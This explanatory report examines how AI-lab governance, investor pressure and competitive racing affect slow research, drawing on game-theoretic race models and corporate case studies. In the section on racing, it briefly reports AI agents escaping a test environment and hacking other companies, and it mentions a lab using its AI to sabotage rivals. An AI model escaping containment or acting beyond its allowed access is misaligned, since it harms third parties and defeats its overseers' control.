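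| What happens | Founders' share of the company | Founders' share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| They own 10 of 100 shares | 10% | 52.6% |
| The company then issues 20 one-vote shares | 8.3% | 47.6% |
| It issues 20 non-voting shares instead | 8.3% | 52.6% |
| The founders sell half their shares, which then carry one vote each | 5% | 34.5% |

In 2012 Google proposed a class of non-voting shares that it could use to pay employees and buy companies without diluting its founders' votes. Page and Brin defended the plan in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* by pointing to Android, which took more than three years to reach its first handset and another three to catch on. The plan needed a majority of the votes, which Page, Brin and Schmidt held, so other shareholders couldn't block it. The Independent, which put the founders' stake at under 17%, mocked them for implying that nobody else could make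 long-term decisions.

Non-voting shares also create a loophole, because a founder can sell all of them without losing a vote. Page, Brin and Schmidt therefore agreed to "stapling", which meant that whenever one of them sold a non-voting share, he also had to sell a ten-vote share or convert one into a one-vote share. The rule lapses once the founders' combined stake falls below a threshold.

A sunset clause goes further and ends the extra votes. It may take effect on a fixed date, such as seven or ten years after the IPO, or when a founder dies, leaves the company or sells most of their stock. The usual argument for sunsets is that investors who trusted a founder at 30 haven't agreed to accept control by the same person at 70, or by that person's children. But a fixed date can hurt slow research well before it arrives, because a founder who will lose control in year seven has a reason to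 avoid any project that will still look like a waste of money then. A clause that depends on the founder leaving avoids this problem, but it lets a founder who has lost interest in research stay in charge for decades.

### Anthropic's case for guardians

Anthropic explained its trust in 2023 by pointing to externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public can't charge a lab for putting them at risk. Shareholders can remove or sue directors, who often receive stock as pay, so directors have little reason to put anyone else first. Anthropic thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before and concluded that ordinary corporate governance would serve the public badly.

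The argument also applies to research, since Anthropic's examples of good externalities include R&D that helps whole industries. The earlier research bet costs $1 billion and pays $4 billion on average after eight years. At a required return of 10%, that payoff is worth $1.87 billion today to everyone together. If the lab captures only a quarter of it and the rest goes to other companies and the public, the lab's shareholders get $0.47 billion of that value, so even perfectly patient investors should turn the bet down. A founder would have to be generous to fund it, but guardians with a duty to the public would have a reason to approve it.

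Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC) but thought this wasn't enough. The Harvard law scholars Fried and Reiter explain that a PBC's directors can choose almost any balance between profit and public benefit. The directors' decision stands if they were well informed, had no personal interest in it, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Even directors who fail that test usually owe no damages.

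Members of the public can't sue, because directors of a public benefit corporation owe them no duty. Shareholders in an unlisted company need at least 2% of the shares to sue, which at OpenAI would cost about $25 billion. For listed companies, Delaware law also accepts $2 million worth of stock, which makes it much easier for shareholders to bring a lawsuit.

PBC status helps a board that wants to resist investors. A Delaware court has ruled that PBC directors who sell control of their company don't have the usual duty to get shareholders the best price, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties* (2026). If Twitter had been a PBC, its board could have refused Musk's offer with less legal risk. But a PBC board can still accept such an offer if it prefers the money.

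Anthropic therefore gave independent trustees a special class of stock that lets them elect directors but carries almost no claim on profits. It described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder". The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust's terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but here too the public cannot.

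Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and concentrate on extreme risks. They could, for instance, make sure the company's leaders had reason to check new models for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to be first. Moving chips from a ten-year project to next spring's model would probably count as ordinary strategy, so the trust mainly protects safety work. Other slow research benefits only if the trustees consider it part of the mission. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't yet ready to recommend it to others.

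### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter, whose main example is an ice cream company, think such experiments are riskier than their designers realise, since guardians may do too much as well as too little. They call the guardians "agents without principals". A company can't reward guardians for success, because "benefit to humanity" is too vague to measure, and investors can't replace them if they fail.

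Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through dual-class shares after it went public in 1984. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever accepted an 11-seat independent board, on which it filled two seats and the other nine directors chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and could block uses of the trademark. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

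The board and Unilever kept their conflicts private for about two decades. For example, the board said its objections had stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. But in 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. That July, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law prevented the licensee from boycotting the settlements while selling elsewhere in the country.

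At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever faced lawsuits in the United States and Israel. In June 2022 it settled with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

The independent directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. Unilever cut off funding for the Ben & Jerry's Foundation in June 2025. By the end of that year it had spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum, Ben & Jerry's new owner, imposed a nine-year term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct.

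Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the guardians harmed investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman returned after the board fired him in 2023 and most of the directors left. They call the danger that other guardians will repeat it "Ben & Jerry's risk".

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Charitable trusts and foundations control some very successful companies, which seems to count against Fried and Reiter's argument, but they answer that these owners want profit. A trust has about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and a foundation appoints most of the board of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. The Hershey trust uses its income to run a school, and its trustees would breach their duty if they let the company sacrifice profit for other causes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs dividends to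 support medical research and humanitarian work. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, may have to block a profitable product because it is dangerous.

This distinction is fair for safety, but it makes Novo Nordisk a better guide than Ben & Jerry's for long-term research. A ten-year research bet doesn't usually force a choice between the mission and profit. If it works, shareholders and the public can both gain, and its main opponents are shareholders who want their money sooner.

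The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated aims include giving the company a stable basis for its commercial and research activities. Fried and Reiter accept that the foundation's control deters takeover bids and makes hedge-fund campaigns nearly impossible. A lab that wanted to protect slow research could copy this structure by giving most of its votes to a foundation that would depend on the lab's profits for decades. Because of that dependence, the foundation would be a poor guard against a product that was dangerous but very profitable.

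### The investor kill switch

Fried and Reiter favour an investor kill switch, which they expect to work mostly as a threat. Guardians could push a company some way towards its mission, but they would stop before a large majority of shareholders turned against them. Fried and Reiter doubt that shareholders would use the switch when humanity was really at risk, because most would agree with the guardians by then and the rest might fear public criticism or government intervention.

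That is reassuring only about dangers that shareholders can see. Guardians are most useful when they know something investors don't, such as an alarming result from an unreleased model. Shareholders may not be able to tell a wise warning from an overcautious one, or a good long-term bet from a bad one. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch weakens guardians and makes them more likely to do too little, but they warn regulators not to expect most companies to install guardians without the switch.

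Anthropic included its failsafe because companies rarely get a new structure right on the first try. It raised the majority required to use the failsafe as the trust gained power, since the stakes would be higher by then and Anthropic would have more experience.

How much a kill switch weakens guardians also depends on who holds the votes. Before the IPO, Fried and Reiter noted that each of Anthropic's seven founders seemed to own slightly less than 2% of the company, or almost 14% together. With one vote per share, the founders could have blocked any switch that required more than about 86% of the votes. If founders' shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, founders who own 10% of a company can block any supermajority, because everyone else holds just 47.4% of the votes. Dual-class shares can therefore make an investor kill switch require the founders' consent, unless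 the rules exclude their extra votes.

Guardians can burden a company even if they never use their power to intervene. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that managers and investors also need the agreement of the trust or its directors, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

### How much three companies can prove

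Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, which had no kill switch, both had a public crisis, while Anthropic, which had one, has not had a crisis. But even if the switch made no difference and two of the three companies were bound to have a crisis, there would be a one-in-three chance that Anthropic was the company that avoided it.

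Anthropic's trust is also only about three years old, whereas Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its public crisis. Fried and Reiter admit they don't know why Anthropic has avoided trouble, yet they are confident the switch makes a crisis much less likely. Their reasoning about incentives is sensible, but the record provides very little evidence for it.

The harm to Unilever's investors is also hard to measure. Fried and Reiter point to a fall of almost $10 billion in the company's market value around the time of the announcement, and Gioino puts the fall at $20 to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever had just published disappointing results, and the news story Fried and Reiter cite for the fall linked it to rising commodity prices. They also mention the chief executive's resignation, which their source connects with a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK.

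According to Gioino, the states' pension funds sold almost $1 billion of Unilever holdings, less than 1% of the company's value. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

Whether the guardians achieved the opposite of their aim depends on what would have happened without them. Without an independent board, Unilever would presumably have renewed the licence, and the ice cream would have stayed on sale in the West Bank, as it did. The licensee did end up better off, with permanent rights, though not to the English trademarks. So the guardians mostly failed to change the outcome, which suggests that they had too little power.

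Later events support this reading. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that the judge found the merger agreement gave the board limited powers, which did not include a right to sue on the company's behalf. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments.

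Days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and said it planned to replace its foundation. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen says the company added the directors improperly, while its spokesperson says the appointments follow the merger agreement. An owner that can do this much without a kill switch may not need one, although reaching this point took more than four years of conflict.

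Ben & Jerry's guardians blame its owner. Ben & Jerry's *First Amended Complaint* presents the dispute as Unilever's failure to honour the merger agreement. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, the foundation accused Magnum of withholding money when earlier promises became inconvenient, and Magnum replied that it was committed to funding the foundation. If the guardians are right, AI labs should give their own guardians a clear right to sue and money that the company can't cut off.

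Fried and Reiter think the board strayed from its mission, which had covered matters such as sustainability, charity and farming. The company's charter described that mission as nonpartisan. If they are right, a narrower mission might have prevented the crisis without giving investors a way to switch off the board's powers. Narrowing the mission would be harder for an AI lab, since almost any decision could affect "the long-term benefit of humanity".

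Defenders of mission guardians can also argue that investors knew the terms when they invested. OpenAI told its early investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter agree that investor losses don't prove failure if the mission benefits.

Critics also object that even if guardians do their job well and make one lab abandon a profitable but dangerous project, rivals without guardians will rush to take it up, and the public will gain little. This is less of a problem for slow research. Rivals gain nothing when a lab starts a ten-year project, unless the project uses so much compute that the lab falls behind in the meantime.

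## The view that no single company can hold back in a race

A lab with patient investors and a founder nobody can remove can still drop slow research because a rival might reach AGI first. People who hold the fourth view think this competition is the main problem, whoever controls the lab.

Many people inside the labs agree. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition which said that no lab could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But Altman said that summer that OpenAI had paused model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. So a lab can pause on its own after a serious enough incident. The fourth view is more plausible for research that would leave a lab behind its rivals for years.

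### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early formal model of the problem. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

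A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If μ is 2, the strongest possible team starts two points ahead of the weakest, so the weakest can close only half the gap by dropping every precaution.

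Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so the team gains se whenever the cut turns a loss into a win. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain, εse/μ, equals the cost, ε/n, when

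s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. This level of safety is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. Extra rivals make each team more reckless because a team that will probably lose the race anyway has less reason to avoid risks.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader has safety level s and a lead of Δ over the next team. To overtake, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would be about s − Δ if it overtook and s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is Δ/e or less, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader takes only 30% of the possible precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With a lead of 1 and the same enmity,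 it could take all of them.

There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then gamble and strong ones are more careful. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

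In this model, knowing more about the teams' strength makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. If teams know only their own strength, the reckless ones are weak and seldom win. If they also know each other's, even a very strong leader cuts corners when a rival is close behind. At lower enmity, knowing every team's strength can be safer than knowing only one's own, but the teams are always safest when they know neither their own strength nor their rivals'.

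More teams usually increase the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins. Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. For example, halving it would cut the risk from 60% to 20% for five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own.

In 2013 the paper said that real AI groups were close to knowing nothing, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Labs now know much more. They can predict fairly well how much extra compute will improve their models, and public tests compare those models within days of release. If the model in the paper is right, this knowledge has made the race more dangerous.

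The model applies quite directly to slow safety research, since a lab that moves chips from safety to capability lowers s to get a higher score. It applies less well to slow research that would eventually make a lab's AI more capable, because the model has no passage of time in which c could rise.

### When a lead calms the race

In the Oxford model the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this. Their racers are two states building a dangerous military technology. If state 1 has a score of k₁ and state 2 a score of k₂, state 1 wins with probability

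e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity as before. m is the race's "decisiveness", or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

When a small lead has little effect on who wins, states gain little by cutting corners, so both are careful. As a small lead matters more (as m rises), they generally take more risks. If capabilities are public, states that find they are far apart compete less, because the leader is secure and the laggard has little hope of winning. States that find they are close together drop precautions to get ahead. In the paper's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

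Listing on the stock market forces labs to publish more about their progress. Tallarita favoured such disclosure, but rivals read the filings too, and two labs that discover they are almost level could both speed up.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching widely for something that works. Scaling current AI methods looks like iteration. Looking for a replacement seems closer to a wide search, so labs may have less reason to race to find one.

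Four historical cases illustrate the model. In the late 1950s, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving his claims. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. This fits the model's prediction that a state that privately thinks it is weak will take more risks. But the four cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, can only illustrate the theory.

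The paper also considers a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This seems closer to AI, where several labs run risky experiments before anyone wins. Each racer then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If the loser's precautions count for 40% of overall safety, the states know nothing about their capabilities, and enmity is at its maximum, precautions fall by up to 40%.

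A laggard doesn't always gamble, though. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model a race between states that can wait until they understand a technology better. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile to the leader waits unless it catches up, while one that is capable and very hostile cuts corners. By this logic, the most dangerous lab would be one that is slightly behind and strongly opposed to the leader winning.

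### How racing shortens research

A lab can go faster by choosing an easier project as well as by giving up precautions. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, model companies that choose which inventions to pursue, and find that they race towards easy projects even when harder ones are worth more.

For example, suppose two labs each choose between a quick method and a slow one. The quick method produces something worth 10 and succeeds at a rate of 0.2 a year, so a lab working alone would wait five years on average. The slow method produces something worth 14 and succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year, for an average wait of ten years. The first lab to succeed gets the full value of what it produces, and the other gets nothing. The labs' investors are perfectly patient, so a payoff is worth the same to them whenever it arrives.

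A lab with no rival would choose the slow method, because 14 is more than 10. With a rival, its chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of both rates. A quick lab therefore beats a slow one two times out of three. On average, the lab gets:

| | Rival is slow | Rival is quick |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is slow | 7 | 4.67 |
| Lab is quick | 6.67 | 5 |

Each lab does best to use the same method as its rival, whether slow or quick. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both labs prefer the outcome in which both are slow, and neither would cheat if it trusted the other. In this example, a lab should choose the slow method whenever it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Believable promises would be enough to keep both labs slow, without enforcement.

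If the slow method is worth 13 instead of 14, trust no longer helps. Two slow labs then get 6.5 each, but either could get 6.67 by switching to the quick method. A slow lab facing a quick one gets 4.33, less than the 5 it would get by being quick too. Each lab therefore does better with the quick method whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 5 when they could have had 6.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the labs need an enforceable agreement.

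Adding a third lab has the same effect, even if the slow method is still worth 14. Three slow labs get 4.67 each, but one that switches to the quick method gets 5. A lab that is certain all its rivals will stay slow will do the same only if the slow method is worth at least 13.33 with two labs, 15 with three and 16.67 with five. With very many labs, the slow method would have to be worth almost 20, nearly twice as much as the quick method, because it is half as fast.

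Nobody in this example is impatient, so replacing the investors with a foundation or an all-powerful founder would change nothing unless the new owner cared about something other than the lab's own payoff. This is the fourth view's best reply to people who want to fix corporate governance first. But racing does deliver results sooner, which a patient waiting for a drug might well prefer. Two quick labs produce the first success after two and a half years on average, compared with five years for two slow ones.

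Real labs can also work on both methods at once, and a lab that loses one race can enter the next. Both would weaken the pressure, as would an incentive to choose hard problems. Bryan and Lemus find that companies sometimes choose difficult inventions because they can keep more of the value. A lab might therefore fund slow research because its rivals would struggle to copy the result.

Policy can't easily correct the choice of projects. Patents and prizes reward inventions that exist, but fixing the problem would require a policy to account for inventions that companies could have made and didn't. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes may even be worse than no policy. The mission guardians of an AI lab would have a similar difficulty. They can question a dangerous product that the lab wants to release,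 but they may never hear about a slow method that nobody proposed because it would have lost the race.

Larger rewards can make matters worse. *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2020) points out that they attract more competitors, and that the extra competition shifts effort towards less promising inventions that are quicker to finish. The paper studies drug development during Covid-19, when developers could choose between vaccines and treatments, and between new compounds and repurposed ones. The same reasoning suggests that trillion-dollar valuations could increase total AI research while shortening the typical project.

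### Scientists who rush

The best measurements of racing come from structural biology, the field that works out the shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. (This is Carolyn Stein, not the Jeremy Stein who modelled short-termism.) The archive suits the question because it scores how well each structure fits the experimental data and records when teams collected their data and submitted the result.

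Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. To estimate how important a protein looked before anyone had solved its structure, they predicted citations from facts such as its type, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Scientists were over 60% more likely to be in a race for the high-potential proteins, although races were uncommon even there, at about 10%. They finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but with quality 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, the typical high-potential structure was worse than about three quarters of the low-potential ones.

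The quality gap might exist because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, but size doesn't capture everything that makes a protein hard. So Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures appeared in a publication, compared with 83% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply. The difference between these groups and everyone else suggests that competition shortened work on high-potential proteins by more than four months, or about 20%, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

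A survey experiment supports this. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the rest that this was unlikely. Those who were told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned 3.4% fewer checks, by the survey's index. Only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, and scientists may not do what they say they would. But more than 8,000 replies from a wider range of fields gave broadly similar results.

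Other teams later repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again. They usually had to start from scratch, at about $120,000 a structure, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

A university laboratory has no shareholders, so this is good evidence that competition can make researchers hurry even without pressure from investors. It's weaker evidence that competition drives them away from important long projects, because the scientists crowded into work on the most important proteins and then rushed it. Hill and Stein also expect less racing where researchers disagree about which projects are promising, or are trying to open a new line of inquiry. An unfashionable ten-year project at an AI lab fits that description. The lab's leaders needn't worry much that a rival will finish it first, though they may still worry about diverting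 chips from next spring's model.

### Whether being first wins a lasting prize

All of this depends on how much the winner gets and how little is left for everyone else. In the example with two labs and a slow method worth 13, both labs chose the quick method because the loser got nothing. Suppose instead that the loser keeps working and eventually earns a fifth of what its result would have been worth to a winner:

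| | Rival is slow | Rival is quick |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is slow | 7.8 | 6.07 |
| Lab is quick | 7.33 | 6 |

The slow method is now the better choice whatever the rival does, which ends the dilemma. This only requires the loser's share to be above about 18%.

Scientists who lose a race can still do fairly well. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race to publish a protein structure were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, though winners got more attention. Structural biologists still rush. Rewards for runners-up may help keep researchers willing to choose slow projects without stopping them from hurrying once they have started.

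The argument that the prize is much bigger in AI depends on what the first AGI could do for its owner. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it would be extremely powerful. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the leading project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. Such a lead is usually expected to go to the first lab to have AI do its AI research, because that lab might keep improving faster than its rivals until none could catch up.

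The argument that a small lead will last often leaves out a step. Suppose two labs are three months apart, and each doubles its research speed when it reaches a certain level of capability. In the three months before the second lab gets there, the leader does six months' worth of work at the old speed, which doubles its lead in capability. But the second lab then speeds up too, and it reaches every later level three months after the leader, as before. For the lead to last, the leader has to use those three months to do something the follower can't undo, such as buying up most of the available chips, winning customers who then find it hard to leave, or using its AI to sabotage the rival. If progress becomes fast enough, three months might be plenty of time for that.

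The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that any lab will get such a chance. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will change the world at the speed at which people and organisations learn to use it, as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and their work. A lab that invents a better model still has to turn it into products, and its customers have to change how they operate, which gives rivals time to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A very capable AI gets power only if people give it access or fail to stop it from taking access.

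They think haste can be bad for business too. Uber and Cruise gave up on self-driving cars after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo kept expanding.

The commercial race so far supports them on one point, that being first has helped companies for a year or two but not permanently. OpenAI released ChatGPT before Anthropic had a product on the market, but by November 2026 Anthropic was the more valuable of the two.

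Judging by Anthropic's revenue, however, AI adoption has been faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that programmers take up new tools much sooner than hospitals or courts do. People who expect one lab to gain a decisive lead can also say that we can learn little from today's market, because no lab has yet fully automated AI research.

Share prices can't settle whether the race will have one winner or several. An investor who thinks one lab will win $10 trillion and the others nothing might pay $1.5 trillion for a company with a 15% chance of winning. An investor who expects several labs to prosper might pay the same.

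Lab leaders' beliefs may matter more than who is right, since a lab will race for a prize that doesn't exist if its leaders are sure it does. The same belief can also discourage long projects even in a lab with no rivals. If you expect AI to take over most research within two years, it makes sense to put off a ten-year project and let the AI do it later.

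## Whether stock markets shorten research horizons

Who owns a lab's shares may also affect how long its leaders are willing to wait for results. People disagree about whether shareholders make companies impatient. Economists have studied the question for decades in other industries, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Listed companies appear to spend at least as much on research as private ones, and possibly a good deal more, but their research tends to be more conventional.

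### What finance chiefs admit

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed senior finance executives at 401 companies in late 2003 about what they would do if they were about to miss a quarterly earnings target. Almost 80% of those at listed companies said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% would delay a new project even if this cost the company some value. Only 8% would change their accounting assumptions.

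The executives also considered a more exact problem. Their company's investors require a return of 12%, and late in the quarter a project comes up that would return 16% at no unusual risk. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 a share, and the project would reduce this quarter's earnings by ten cents. The executives' willingness to go ahead depended on where that would leave them:

| Earnings per share with the project | Average chance of going ahead |
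|---|---|
| $1.90 (meets the forecast) | 80% |
| $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.30 | 52% |

Turning the project down is a modest mistake in every row. If the project cost $100 million and paid off after a year, rejecting it would lose the company about $3.6 million of value.

The executives' reasons resemble Stein's model, in which investors expect managers to inflate earnings and so penalise any who don't. The executives said investors believe a healthy company can always find another cent or two of earnings per share, and so take a missed target as a sign of serious trouble. One finance chief compared this reaction to seeing a cockroach and assuming there are hundreds more behind the walls.

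Technology companies were more willing than others to cut discretionary spending (90% against 79%) and to delay projects (72% against 53%). Unprofitable companies were more willing to delay projects than profitable ones (71% against 51%). This counts against the idea that unprofitable companies escape this pressure, although some of them may have been willing to delay projects because they were short of cash.

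The 46 private companies in the survey gave much the same answers as the listed ones, which weakens the case for blaming the stock market. Among the private companies, 86% would cut discretionary spending and 59% would delay a project. They seem to have worried more about their lenders than about share prices. 70% said that meeting earnings targets helped them avoid breaking the terms of their loans, compared with 27% of listed companies.

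Only about a tenth of the executives whom Graham and colleagues approached took part, and people don't always do what they say they would. The spending question also grouped research with advertising and maintenance, and an executive who would postpone repairs to improve one quarter's earnings might still protect a ten-year research programme.

### When the chief executive can sell

Companies often pay chief executives in shares that they can't sell until the shares "vest" several years later. Many executives sell at that point, which puts them in a situation close to that of the manager in Stein's model. The vesting date depends on a grant made years earlier, so it probably has little to do with how good the company's current projects are.

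Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2012), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that companies held back investment in quarters when more of the chief executive's stock was due to vest. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting stock was associated with an annualised fall in investment growth of 0.2% of the company's assets, or 11% of the average investment rate. Companies also tended to issue more favourable earnings guidance in those quarters.

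This is better evidence than a survey because it concerns what companies actually did. But investment here includes buildings and machines as well as research. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) adds that even if an incentive causes a cut in investment, it's hard to show that the cut was short-sighted, because the chief executive may have cancelled a project that deserved to be cancelled.

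### Companies that almost went public

Comparing a company's research before and after its IPO can be misleading, because companies often go public soon after a breakthrough and their next inventions are likely to be less impressive even if they had stayed private. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) therefore compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private.

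Some companies might withdraw their filings because their research is going badly, which would bias the comparison. Bernstein therefore used movements of the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, in the two months after each filing. A fall in the index makes a company more likely to withdraw but probably doesn't otherwise affect how its inventions compare with others in the same field. Almost a third of the withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst.

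Bernstein measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, compared with other patents from the same year and field. In the five years after an IPO, average quality fell by about 40%, while companies that stayed private continued as before, according to Andrews's (2013) summary for Stanford's business school. Inventors at the newly listed companies were about 18% more likely to leave, and the patents of those who stayed fell in quality by 48%.

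In an earlier draft, Bernstein (2011) put the overall fall at 50%. The draft also reports that the number of patents didn't change, so these companies kept inventing but chose more ordinary projects. Within five years, patents acquired through takeovers made up more than a fifth of their portfolios and were of higher quality than the ones they produced themselves.

Impatient shareholders are only one possible cause of the fall in quality. An inventor who has just become rich may want to leave or work less, and after an IPO each inventor owns a smaller share of the next invention. Bernstein couldn't rule out these explanations. But quality fell less at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board. Holding both positions makes a chief executive harder to remove and presumably has little direct effect on inventors, which suggests that pressure on managers was at least part of the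 cause.

The draft counted citations only in the year a patent was granted and the three years after, so an invention that took a decade to matter would look unimportant. The results are therefore good evidence that companies became less inventive after going public, but weaker evidence about their longest-term research.

### More research of a safer kind

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed companies with similar private ones and found that the listed companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, as one would expect if shareholders were the cause. *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, by Asker and Ljungqvist, describes a database of private companies with around 300,000 company-years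 from 2001 to 2011. But the 2015 comparison measured investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machines, so it doesn't show whether listed companies neglected research.

*Investment differences between public and private firms* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2021) used a representative sample of American corporate tax returns, which record research spending. Contrary to Asker and colleagues, it found that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital. Listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research, relative to their assets, than similar private ones.

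Companies with big research plans may be more likely to go public. *The Long and Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, partly addresses this by following companies that changed status. These companies devoted a larger share of their investment to research after an IPO and a smaller share after going private. A company might still time its IPO to pay for research it had already planned, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders generally deprive research of funding.

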